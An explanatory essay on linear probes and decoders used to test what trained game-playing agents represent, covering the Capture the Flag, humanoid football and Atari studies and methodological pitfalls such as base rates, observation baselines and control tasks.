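# Testing what a trained agent knows: linear probes of the present and decoders of the future

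## What does it mean to say that a trained agent knows something?

Probing is a way of finding out what information an artificial neural network holds while it runs. A researcher freezes a trained network and fits a much smaller model to predict some fact from the numbers inside it. If the small model predicts well on cases it wasn't fitted on, those numbers must carry information about the fact. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to 2015 work on word representations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied it to image classifiers, which handled one picture at a time. It called the small models "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A network that plays a long game is harder to study, because it has to retain information, and perhaps look ahead, and its designers never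 specified what it should retain.

### Agents, policies and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a trained network that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. During training, it receives a numerical reward for what it does, such as a point for capturing a flag, but isn't told the correct action. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that tend to bring more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into actions. Training can produce a policy that beats strong human players without giving researchers any description of what the network has learned about the game.

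*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a convenient example, an agent trained at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag. In this video game, two teams try to carry each other's flag home. Fifteen times a second, the agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel picture of the game from its own position and chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging opponents. It never sees the map from above, and it can't see an opponent behind a wall, even when that opponent matters to its next move.

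This is partial observation, and it changes what a policy has to be. If the current picture showed everything, a rule from pictures to actions would do. Since it does not, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, define a policy as a mapping from histories to actions, where a history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. A five-minute game of Capture the Flag runs to 4,500 steps, so histories become long. A recurrent network copes by carrying a summary forward and updating it at every step:

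h_t = u(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the new input (the latest observation, usually together with the previous action), u is the update the network has learned, and h_t is the hidden state, which consists of the numbers inside the network at one moment, including any memory carried from earlier steps. Some agents, including the Capture the Flag agent, also have a separate memory store. In a plain recurrent agent, the hidden state is the only place to keep information about something seen ten seconds ago and no longer in view.

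There is a theoretical reason to expect an agent's hidden state to contain useful facts. Lambrechts and colleagues call the ideal summary of a history the belief, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything observed so far. An agent that had the belief could discard the history and still act optimally. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks only to estimate future reward, in small test environments where they could compute or approximate the belief separately. As training went on, the hidden states shared more information with beliefs about the variables that mattered for good play, and less with beliefs about variables that did not. So training on reward alone can lead a network to track the world, at least the parts that affect reward. However, this comparison needs a known mathematical model of the environment, which is much more than probes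 need, and no one can write down the exact belief for a three-dimensional game with four players.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to find out if the hidden state registers whether the agent is carrying the flag. She freezes the agent's weights so that the later fitting can't change them. She then lets the agent play hundreds of games and, at every step, saves the hidden state h with a label y that equals 1 if the agent is carrying the flag and 0 if it is not. The game engine already tracks who holds what, so the labels take no extra work. The fact to be predicted, here possession of the flag, is called the target.

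Next she fits a linear probe, a linear classifier (or, for a quantity such as distance, a linear regression) that predicts the target from the frozen hidden state:

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and b, and converts the total into a probability.

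In an invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers, and the fitted values are w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. When h = (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives an 88 per cent probability that the agent has the flag. When h = (0.2, 1.0), the total is −1.1 and the probability is about 0.25. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the average penalty over all the saved pairs, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label. In the first case the penalty is 0.13 if the agent really had the flag and 2.13 if it did not, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. Alain and Bengio point out that this optimisation is convex, which means that fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

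The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary through the space of hidden states (a line in the two-number example, a hyperplane in general), and w points at right angles to it, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The probe succeeds when moments with the flag lie mostly on one side and moments without it lie mostly on the other. Real hidden states are larger. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, fits its probes to 2,048 numbers at a time. It keeps them linear because a more powerful model might work out the answer itself from information that the network had not organized.

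The last step is to score the probe on episodes, here whole games, that were not used to fit it. At fifteen steps a second, an agent that carries the flag for ten seconds produces 150 hidden states that closely resemble one another. If some of these go into the fitting set and the rest into the test set, the probe can do well by recognising that particular flag carry. The same precaution applies wherever states come in sequences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes the written reasoning of language models, never tests a probe on a chain of reasoning used to fit it.

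### Reading the score

Suppose the held-out games yield 1,000 moments, the agent holds the flag in 100 of them, and the researcher counts any probability above 0.5 as a "yes".

| | Probe output: yes | Probe output: no |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the flag | 80 | 20 |
| Agent does not hold it | 40 | 860 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which in the example is 940 of 1,000, or 94 per cent. Always answering no would already score 90 per cent. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore reports a probe's gain over always giving the most common answer, as a fraction of the largest possible gain: (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority). In the example this is 0.04 / 0.10, or 40 per cent.

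Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, here 80 of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the true cases that the probe finds, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Either is easy to raise alone (a probe that always answers yes has perfect recall), so researchers often combine them in F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 is 0.73. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, and it ignores the 860 easy cases where the probe correctly answers no. When there are more than two possible answers, researchers can compute F1 for each answer and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

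All of these depend on the cut-off of 0.5, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots recall against the share of negative cases wrongly called positive as the cut-off is lowered. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive moment receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two moments with the flag score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The moment with the flag scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

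AUC does not account for how rare the target is. If the agent held the flag in 10 of the 1,000 moments and the probe's two error rates stayed the same, the probe would find 8 true cases and raise about 44 false alarms. Precision would drop from 67 to about 15 per cent, although the AUC could stay the same. For rare events, it is therefore useful to see both AUC and precision.

### Four claims in one sentence

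Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has knowledge of a feature of the game if a linear probe can decode that feature accurately enough from the agent's recurrent hidden state. This definition is clear and makes the claim testable. It is also much weaker than what most readers will understand by "the agent knows that it has the flag", which can mean at least four different things.

The weakest claim is that the fact is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state. The claim has to specify the kind of probe. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that when Li and colleagues looked for the state of a board game inside a language model, linear probes had high error rates, while small non-linear ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Later work did find a linear form. A failed probe therefore shows only that this probe found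 nothing in these data, not that the network lacks the information.

A more demanding claim is that the fact is easier to read from the hidden state than from the agent's inputs. The Capture the Flag display shows each player its own flag status, so a score for "do I hold the flag?" might reflect little more than a copy of the screen. Processing cannot add information about the world, a result known as the data processing inequality, but it can rearrange information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains the whole image but which no one could interpret in time to run away. When they placed probes along ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last point they measured. A recurrent agent's hidden state draws on the whole history,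 so it can hold more information than the current observation, though never more than the full sequence of inputs so far. The usual check is an observation baseline, which is the same probe trained on the agent's inputs instead of its hidden state. How to interpret the comparison depends on whether those inputs include past observations.

Neither claim is about behaviour. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the agent, and Belinkov stresses that the probe's success leaves open whether the original network uses the information it finds. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) accordingly describes its own probe results as predictive rather than causal. Claiming that the fact affects the agent's actions requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the hidden state and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the running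 example, she could push the hidden state along w when the agent has no flag and see whether the agent turns for home. She should also try a push of equal size in a random direction, as *When Does Reward Teach State?* does, since any large enough disturbance may alter what an agent does. The intervention can give a positive result even if the fact is no easier to decode from the hidden state than from the inputs, because the agent might act on the flag display while the display remains just as easy to read off the screen.

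The strongest of the four claims is that the agent is planning for something. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for this: the agent must form plans, which they understand as sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. A probe that predicts the agent's future does not show that the agent meets these conditions. For example, a probe might predict, from the hidden state when the agent picks up the flag, that it will be standing in its own base twenty seconds later. The probe would score just as well on an agent that runs home out of habit whenever it carries a flag, without comparing alternatives or foreseeing consequences.

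That last example also has a different kind of target. The game engine stores whether the agent holds the flag now, so the researcher can copy that label when recording the hidden state. The engine has no record yet of where the agent will be in twenty seconds, and it may never have one of what the agent intends. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) faced this problem with a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. They trained their decoders (models, linear or not, that predict a target from a frozen hidden state) on labels computed partly from the decoders' own later predictions. When does a high score, from a linear probe of the present or a decoder of the future, justify the claim that an agent knows something, uses it, or plans for it?

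## What have linear probes found in game-playing agents?

### Two hundred questions about Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues expected that an agent able to beat strong human players at Capture the Flag would have learned a rich description of the game. To test this, they wrote 40 yes-or-no questions and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it. The resulting 200 features included "Did I see my teammate recently?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?". The game engine supplied the true answers. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each feature, using 4.5 million game situations, as many as one player meets in 1,000 five-minute games.

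The agent is called FTW, short for "For The Win". It has two recurrent cores, one that updates at every step and one that updates once every several steps, and each probe reads the states of both. The probes were balanced logistic regressions, so the rarer answer to a question counted as much in the fitting as the more common one. The researchers scored them using three-fold cross-validation by episode. They divided the games into three groups, fitted a probe on two, tested it on the third, and repeated this until every group had served as the test.

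The paper highlights the feature "both flags are stray", meaning that both flags are lying away from their bases. A probe of the FTW agent detected this feature with an AUC of 91 per cent, against 70 per cent for a probe of a baseline agent. An agent sees only what is in front of it, and the two flags may be far apart, so a good score plausibly depends on memory. Jaderberg and colleagues cite the result as an example of how well the FTW agent retains information about the past.

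The cause of the 21-point gap is less clear. The baseline learned by playing against copies of itself, was rewarded with the game's standard points, and had a single recurrent core. The FTW agent learned in a population of 30 agents, with rewards that an evolutionary process adjusted during training, and had a second core and an external memory. Any of these differences might have made stray flags easier to decode.

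The researchers also probed the agent at several stages of its training, which lasted about 450,000 games. Facts about its own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and about the teammate's situation came later. The agent's internal rewards changed in a similar order. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. This fits with what Lambrechts and colleagues found in much smaller environments, where training on reward favoured the variables that mattered for reward. However, the two sequences only resemble each other, and nobody varied the rewards to see whether the order of learning would change with them.

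Some facts ended up in single neurons. For each feature, the researchers looked for the single neuron and activation threshold that best separated "yes" from "no". They called a neuron highly selective if this rule was right on more than 97 per cent of the steps in 100 games. The FTW agent had four such neurons and the baseline had two. One of the FTW agent's neurons was active only when the teammate held the flag. This fact could be decoded from many neurons together after 45,000 games, and from one neuron by about 200,000 games. The 97 per cent cutoff is easier to meet for rare states. If the teammate held the flag in only 2 per cent of steps, always answering "no" would be right 98 per cent of the time.

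The study compares trained agents with one another and with an untrained copy of the FTW network, but it has no observation baseline, which matters because the display shows flag status. The researchers traced which pixels most affected a neuron that registers whether an opponent holds the flag. Those pixels were first on the flag carrier, then on the on-screen information after the carrier was tagged and the flag was returned. So the agent probably gets at least some of its flag knowledge directly from the display.

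### How far ahead the questions looked

Some of the 200 features in the Capture the Flag study concern the future, so Raiman and colleagues' paper on OpenAI Five is only partly right about that study when it describes earlier work of this kind as assessing an agent's current state. The Capture the Flag researchers could label the future features easily because they had recorded whole games and could copy the answer for one frame from the log of a later one.

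These features cover only a short time ahead, however. The agent acts 15 times a second, so 20 frames are at most about 1.3 seconds, and much of what is true now will still be true then. Suppose that an agent typically carries the flag for ten seconds, or 150 steps. At 130 of those steps it will still be carrying the flag 20 steps later, so a forecast that nothing changes would be right about 87 per cent of the time. A probe's score is evidence of foresight only if it beats this forecast. Jaderberg and colleagues report scores for each time offset, but in the text they describe the past as especially well encoded and make no comparable claim about the future. Their probes did reach beyond the present, but over a much shorter range than the long-term plans that interested Raiman and colleagues.

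### Humanoid football, with a baseline

Three years later, another DeepMind group repeated the analysis on a different game and added the missing baseline. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play two-against-two football. Each player controls 56 joints and chooses a new action every 30 milliseconds. Its observations are numbers, not images, and describe its own posture and the positions and velocities of the ball, the goalposts and the other players relative to itself.

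The researchers took 500,000 time steps from 512 games and labelled each with yes-or-no features such as "agent closest to ball". (The paper counts 44 features, but its results table lists 39.) For each feature, they fitted a linear probe on the raw observations, a linear probe on the hidden state, and a nonlinear probe (a small two-layer neural network) on the hidden state. The observation probe received five consecutive observations so that it could estimate velocities. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the share of true cases and the share of false cases that the probe classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.

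| Feature | Linear probe on observations | Linear probe on hidden state | Nonlinear probe on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Agent closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agent in the away half | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Teammate on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Opponent on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

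Of the 39 features in the full table, 36 have a higher average score from the hidden state than from the observations. One example is "agent closest to the ball". The observations include the positions of the ball and of the other players' hands, feet and pelvis, which is nearly always enough information to work out the answer. But doing so requires comparing distances, and a linear probe can only add up weighted coordinates. In computing its hidden state, the network has done enough of the comparison for a weighted sum to succeed. This is good evidence for the second of the four claims distinguished earlier, that a fact is easier to read from the hidden state than from the inputs.

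A linear probe of the hidden state scores 0.99 on "agent on the ground", the highest score in the table. This shows almost nothing about what the agent has learned, because a linear probe gets 0.98 from the observations alone. A ranking by hidden-state score would put this feature far above "agent closest to the ball", even though the hidden state improves on the observations much more for the latter.

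Information about fallen players became harder to read. For "opponent on the ground", the linear probe dropped from 0.85 on the observations to 0.68 on the hidden state, and the nonlinear probe hardly did better. The nonlinear probe should have recovered more if the network had only stored the fact in a more complicated form, so the network has probably discarded some of the information, although a larger probe might still find it. Liu and colleagues suggest that such features may matter less to the agent's behaviour. Another of their experiments gives this some indirect support. They moved one object at a time to a random place on the pitch and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. Even late in training, moving the ball changed it about ten times as much as moving an opponent. But that experiment tested the effect of opponents' positions, and the hidden state does represent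 some facts about position fairly well ("opponent closest to the ball" rose from 0.62 to 0.80).

The observation probe gets only five steps of input, or about an eighth of a second, whereas the hidden state can carry information from the whole game. This complicates the comparison because, when a feature depends on earlier events, the hidden state may score better due to memory. A baseline with a longer history might close the gap. This explanation is less plausible for a purely geometric fact, such as who is closest to the ball.

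The other complication is that the researchers assigned time steps to the fitting and test sets at random, without keeping games together. The 512 games contain about 750,000 steps, so a sample of 500,000 takes about two in every three, and most test steps will have had a near-identical neighbour 30 milliseconds away in the fitting set. The Capture the Flag study avoided this by splitting its data by episode. The effect on the linear scores may be small, because a logistic regression has few weights with which to memorise particular passages of play. The nonlinear probe has more weights, so its scores deserve more caution.

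### When two probes do not differ significantly

Liu and colleagues compared a nonlinear probe with a linear one to test whether the hidden state stores information in a simple form. If the nonlinear probe does no better, the rest of the network should also be able to access the information easily. For each feature, they ran a t-test on the difference in performance between the two probes. If the difference was not significant, they concluded that the linear probe performs as well as the nonlinear one.

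This conclusion does not follow. A non-significant t-test means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference, and with few or noisy measurements even a large difference may not be surprising. For "teammate intercepting the ball", the linear probe averaged 0.69 and the nonlinear probe 0.73, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13 across random splits of the data. If each average comes from five independent repeats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the nonlinear probe's advantage runs from about −0.13 to +0.21. The non-significant result is therefore compatible with the nonlinear probe being much better than the linear one, or clearly worse.

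To show that two probes perform equally well, researchers need to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say 0.02, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. "Agent closest to the ball" would probably pass this test, since both probes scored 0.88 with hardly any variation, but many other features would not. For 16 of the 39 features, including dribbling and which half the agent is in, the nonlinear probe was significantly better. In these cases the hidden state holds information that a linear probe misses, so the claim that the agent represents features in a simple form is true for only some of them.

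### Stronger players and more predictable futures

In the football study, Liu and colleagues also trained probes to predict features at several distances into the future from the hidden state at one moment. They compared the average accuracy of these probes with the agents' playing strength, measured by Elo, a rating computed from match results that can be used to estimate how likely one player is to beat another. They made one comparison among five agents from their best population, with ratings between 800 and 1,250, and another among the three best agents from each of four populations with different training methods. In both, the probes predicted future features more accurately from the hidden states of stronger agents.

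One explanation is that better players have learned to anticipate the game. Liu and colleagues expected this because studies of human athletes link good performance to the ability to predict how play will develop. Another is that better players produce games that are easier to predict. An agent that rarely falls and moves purposefully towards the ball has a more regular future than one that stumbles about, and this would raise the scores of a probe on its hidden state even if the agent represented only the present. Fitting the same future probes on the observations would help to separate the two explanations. If the observation probes improved with Elo just as much, the predictability of the games would be the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues report the correlation only for the hidden state. They also had just five agents in the first comparison and twelve in the second, and the twelve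 came from training methods that produced players with very different running ability.

### What an untrained network scores

An observation baseline shows how much easier a fact is to read after the network has processed its inputs, but not whether training is responsible. A network with random weights also transforms its inputs, and some of those transformations will happen to make facts easier to read. Results from Atari games show how large this effect can be.

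In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built a probing benchmark from 22 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and each game's programmers used particular bytes for particular facts, such as the ball's position or the current room number. Anand and colleagues used annotated listings of the games' code to find out which byte held what, and identified 308 variables. The benchmark reads the variables' values from memory at every frame, so it needs no human labelling.

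The benchmark tests encoders, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (256 in this case). These encoders have no memory of earlier frames, and in the main comparison the game-playing agents only produce the pictures. After training an encoder, the researchers froze it and fitted a linear probe for each variable. Each variable is a byte, so the probe chooses among 256 possible values. They fitted each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others, after removing duplicates between the two sets. They also left out variables that rarely changed. The score is the average F1.

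On frames from an agent that moved at random, a classifier that always gave the most common answer scored 0.14, and an untrained encoder with random weights scored 0.44. The best encoder trained without labels scored 0.68. Its training method, ST-DIM, teaches the encoder to recognise which frame follows which, both as a whole and patch by patch. Another of these encoders, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, scored 0.40, lower than the untrained encoder.

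The untrained encoder's results varied greatly from game to game. In Pong it scored 0.17 against 0.81 for ST-DIM, but in Hero it scored 0.75 against 0.93. It was also much better at reading scores, clocks and other displays (0.58) than at locating small objects such as balls and missiles (0.19). A researcher who probed a trained agent in Hero and got 0.75 might easily credit the training with a result that the architecture produces without it. The untrained FTW network in the Capture the Flag study provides the same kind of baseline, but unfortunately the highlighted comparison, 91 against 70 per cent, is with another trained agent.

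The Atari results also show that an average over many features can hide gaps in the facts that matter for play. In Boxing, the screen displays the time left in the round. Linear probes on an encoder trained with contrastive predictive coding, a method that learns to pick out the true future of a sequence from false ones, had an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.15 and 0.04 for the opponent's horizontal and vertical position. The clock alone was enough to tell the frames apart, so the encoder could do its training task without representing the boxers well. The Capture the Flag study reports this kind of average when it plots the growth of "game knowledge" during training, so its plot could hide similar gaps.

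### Probes and auxiliary tasks

Anand and colleagues included one more encoder as an upper limit. It had the same architecture as the others and a linear classifier with the same targets, but the classifier's training signal also changed the encoder's weights. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.44 for the untrained, frozen encoder. The 0.38 difference comes from training the encoder on the answers, so it doesn't measure what an encoder learns without them.

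A probe must leave the network unchanged, which distinguishes it from an auxiliary task. An auxiliary task is an extra training objective, added to earning reward, that is meant to help an agent learn more useful internal features. The best-known example from this period is UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. UNREAL is a training method, although Raiman and colleagues cite it as another assessment of an agent's current state. Its experiments measure how well and how quickly agents learn to play, and none involves fitting a probe to a frozen network.

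UNREAL adds three tasks to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm called A3C. In pixel control, the network divides the central part of the picture into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and learns, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels most. In reward prediction, it sees three successive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Since most frames bring no reward, the training examples are chosen so that half of them do. The third task, value replay, gives the network extra practice on recent experience at estimating its total future reward. All of this goes into one quantity that training makes as small as possible:

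L_UNREAL(θ) = L_A3C + λ_VR · L_VR + λ_PC · Σ_c L_Q^(c) + λ_RP · L_RP

Here L_A3C is the penalty from the main algorithm, and the other terms are the penalties from value replay, pixel control (summed over the cells c) and reward prediction. Each λ sets how much its task counts. The symbol θ stands for the agent's own weights. Every task changes θ, including weights that the agent uses to choose its actions. A probe also minimises a penalty, but only over its own w and b, while θ stays fixed.

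On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game environment called Labyrinth, the average score rose from 54 per cent of an expert human's with A3C alone to 87 per cent with all three extra tasks. UNREAL also reached A3C's best performance about ten times as fast. But when Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues had the agent reconstruct its input pictures, it learned faster at first and ended up with worse scores, perhaps because some of its training went into reproducing irrelevant parts of the scene. If a probe's training signal leaked into the agent in the same way, the probe would alter the agent it was meant to measure, possibly for the worse.

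All the agents in the Capture the Flag study, including the baseline, trained with UNREAL's pixel control and reward prediction tasks. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agents' knowledge emerged purely through reinforcement learning, and nobody trained the agents on the 200 questions. But reward prediction is a supervised task, in which the network learns from the correct answer. The rewards came from events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which are close to the subjects of many of the questions. Some of what the probes found may therefore owe more to this task than to the pursuit of reward. Jaderberg and colleagues did not probe a trained agent without the auxiliary tasks, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

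### Putting questions to an agent

In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) used auxiliary tasks and a decoder on the same agent. They placed it in an L-shaped room with a random selection of objects, drawn from 50 shapes and 10 colours, and rewarded it for visiting each object. Some of their agents also had an auxiliary task of predicting what they would see several steps later, given the actions they were about to take. The training signal from this task changed the agent. A separate decoder learned to answer questions about the room from the agent's hidden state, and the researchers blocked its training signal from reaching the agent. The agent kept learning while the decoder learned, so it was not strictly frozen, but the questions could not influence it.

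The questions, written in English, asked for the colour or shape of an object, how many blue objects there were, whether the room contained a cushion, whether there were as many tables as chairs, or what colour the chair near the table was. The templates can produce nearly 56,000 question-answer pairs. The linear method would need a new probe for each fact, but one decoder can handle all the questions because it takes the question as input. The decoder is itself a recurrent network that starts from the agent's hidden state, processes the question, and outputs a one-word answer.

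Das and colleagues scored the answers at the end of each 30-second episode, when the object asked about might have been out of view for a long time. A correct answer therefore usually required the agent to have noticed and remembered the object, even though it was rewarded only for visiting things. They conclude that the agents encode facts about objects, their properties and their spatial relations. They also left some combinations of shape and colour out of the decoder's training, to test whether it could answer questions about new combinations of familiar attributes. From the results they infer that the hidden state is compositional to some degree, meaning that it represents "red" and "chair" in a way that also works for red tables and blue chairs.

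The decoder's flexibility makes a correct answer harder to interpret. Reliable success does show that the hidden state retains the information needed to compare the numbers of tables and chairs. But the agent may have stored only a rough list of what it saw, and the decoder may have learned to count the items and compare the totals. A linear probe could do much less of this computation. A correct answer from a recurrent decoder therefore doesn't establish that the agent itself had worked out that there were as many tables as chairs.

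## What does a probe's accuracy measure?

A probe's score depends on the agent, but also on how common the target is, how plainly the inputs show it, how much the probe can compute on its own, and which situations the agent encountered during recording. Any of these other factors can produce a high score even if the agent has learned little about the target. Most methods for detecting them come from research on language models, and some need changes before they work for agents.

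### When one answer is much more common

Suppose a probe for "is my teammate carrying the flag?" is right 95 per cent of the time, and the teammate has no flag in 92 per cent of the recorded moments. After the correction described earlier for the most common answer, the probe achieves only (0.95 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 37.5 per cent of the available gain. The correction can shrink published scores even more. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) probed GPT-2, an early language model, for whether two phrases in a text refer to the same thing. The linear probe was right 81.2 per cent of the time, but always giving the most common answer would be right 78.3 per cent of the time, so the probe achieved 13 per cent of the available gain.

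The correction is especially important when comparing agents, because the base rate depends on how each agent plays. If a stronger team carries the flag more often, so that "no" is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same 95 per cent accuracy corresponds to 83 per cent of the gain. The correction also magnifies noise. With a 92 per cent majority, one point of accuracy becomes 12.5 points of gain, so a modest difference between two corrected scores may be due to chance.

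### Facts that need no training

A probe can beat a constant answer just because the inputs show the target, as the football agents' observations did for "agent on the ground". The same problem affects tests of whether a language model was trained on a set of test questions. A researcher can fit a probe to separate the suspect questions from questions that can't have been in its training data. But if the latter questions are more recent, they also differ in topic and style. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that on several widely used collections split by date, a classifier with no access to the language model reaches a high AUC.

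Braun's remedy is to subtract a baseline estimated from a placebo comparison, in which the texts differ only in surface features. But when Braun recomputed this baseline with different splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the test allowed for. Including the extra variation raised the one apparently significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. An agent's observation baseline is also an estimate, so a hidden-state score of 0.80 against 0.75 from the observations means little until the researcher knows how much both scores would change with other games.

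Probes of untrained networks can be surprisingly accurate on language too, as they were on some Atari games. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a recurrent language network that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting the words around it. They trained linear probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags, such as "singular noun". A probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.6 per cent on its second. When they replaced the recurrent layers with untrained ones, it was still right 96.3 per cent of the time. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can usually get the tag right if the numbers identify the word.

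Researchers mean different things by an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained representations of single words and randomised the layers after them. Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2, and their linear probe's accuracy on part of speech fell from 89.6 to 38.8 per cent. For an agent, resetting everything tests the effect of all its training, while resetting only the recurrent core tests the effect of learning to combine observations over time. In both cases the untrained network should receive observations recorded from the trained agent's games. If it played its own games, it would mostly wander, and the two probes would be tested on different situations.

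### Has the probe learned the task?

A flexible probe with many labelled examples might learn to compute the target itself, as Das and colleagues' recurrent decoder might have learned to count chairs. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn in this way. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might always be tag 17, whatever the sentence. The network can't have learned these tags, because they have nothing to do with language. The probe can learn them, but only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Since most words in the test sentences also occur in the fitting sentences, memorised tags carry over to the test. The measure is

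selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on ELMo's first recurrent layer, in per cent and percentage points:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on random tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 hardly affects its accuracy on the real task, so the probe had far more capacity than it needed. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, so linear probes can memorise too. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a nonlinear probe did slightly better on the control (93.0) than on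 the real labels (92.3). Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer a comparison to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real task, though not that it did, so the probe's accuracy is poor evidence about the network.

Li and colleagues found a problem with treating control tasks, which use random tags, as tests of the probe alone. When they reset GPT-2's weights, the control accuracy of their nonlinear probe fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent, and that of their linear probe from 48.8 to 35.8. Control accuracy evidently depends on the representation as well, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if it can recognise the word.

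This can reverse a comparison between methods. Li and colleagues trained a prefix, a set of artificial inputs that makes GPT-2 itself output the part of speech, instead of fitting a separate probe. The prefix's selectivity was 19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe, so by that measure the prefix was more likely than the probe to have learned the task by itself. On the reset network, however, the prefix scored 13.1 per cent, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always giving the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8 per cent. By this second test, the prefix learned much less by itself than the probe did.

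Control accuracy also depends on the representation in Hewitt and Liang's results, but there training lowered it. Their linear probe got 75.7 per cent of the random tags right on the untrained recurrent layer, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. They suggest that ELMo's second layer makes word identity harder to read, so a probe there has to rely more on a real representation of part of speech. Training had the opposite effect in GPT-2, perhaps because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still received trained word representations. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes of the same hidden state. Two agents may differ in selectivity because one makes the memorised items easier to identify.

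### The information argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a representation that encodes a fact and a probe that learns it. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which seeing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the target T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

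H(T) is the entropy of the target, the average number of bits needed to specify its value. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If knowing the hidden state reduces that 1 bit to 0.25 bits, the mutual information is 0.75 bits.

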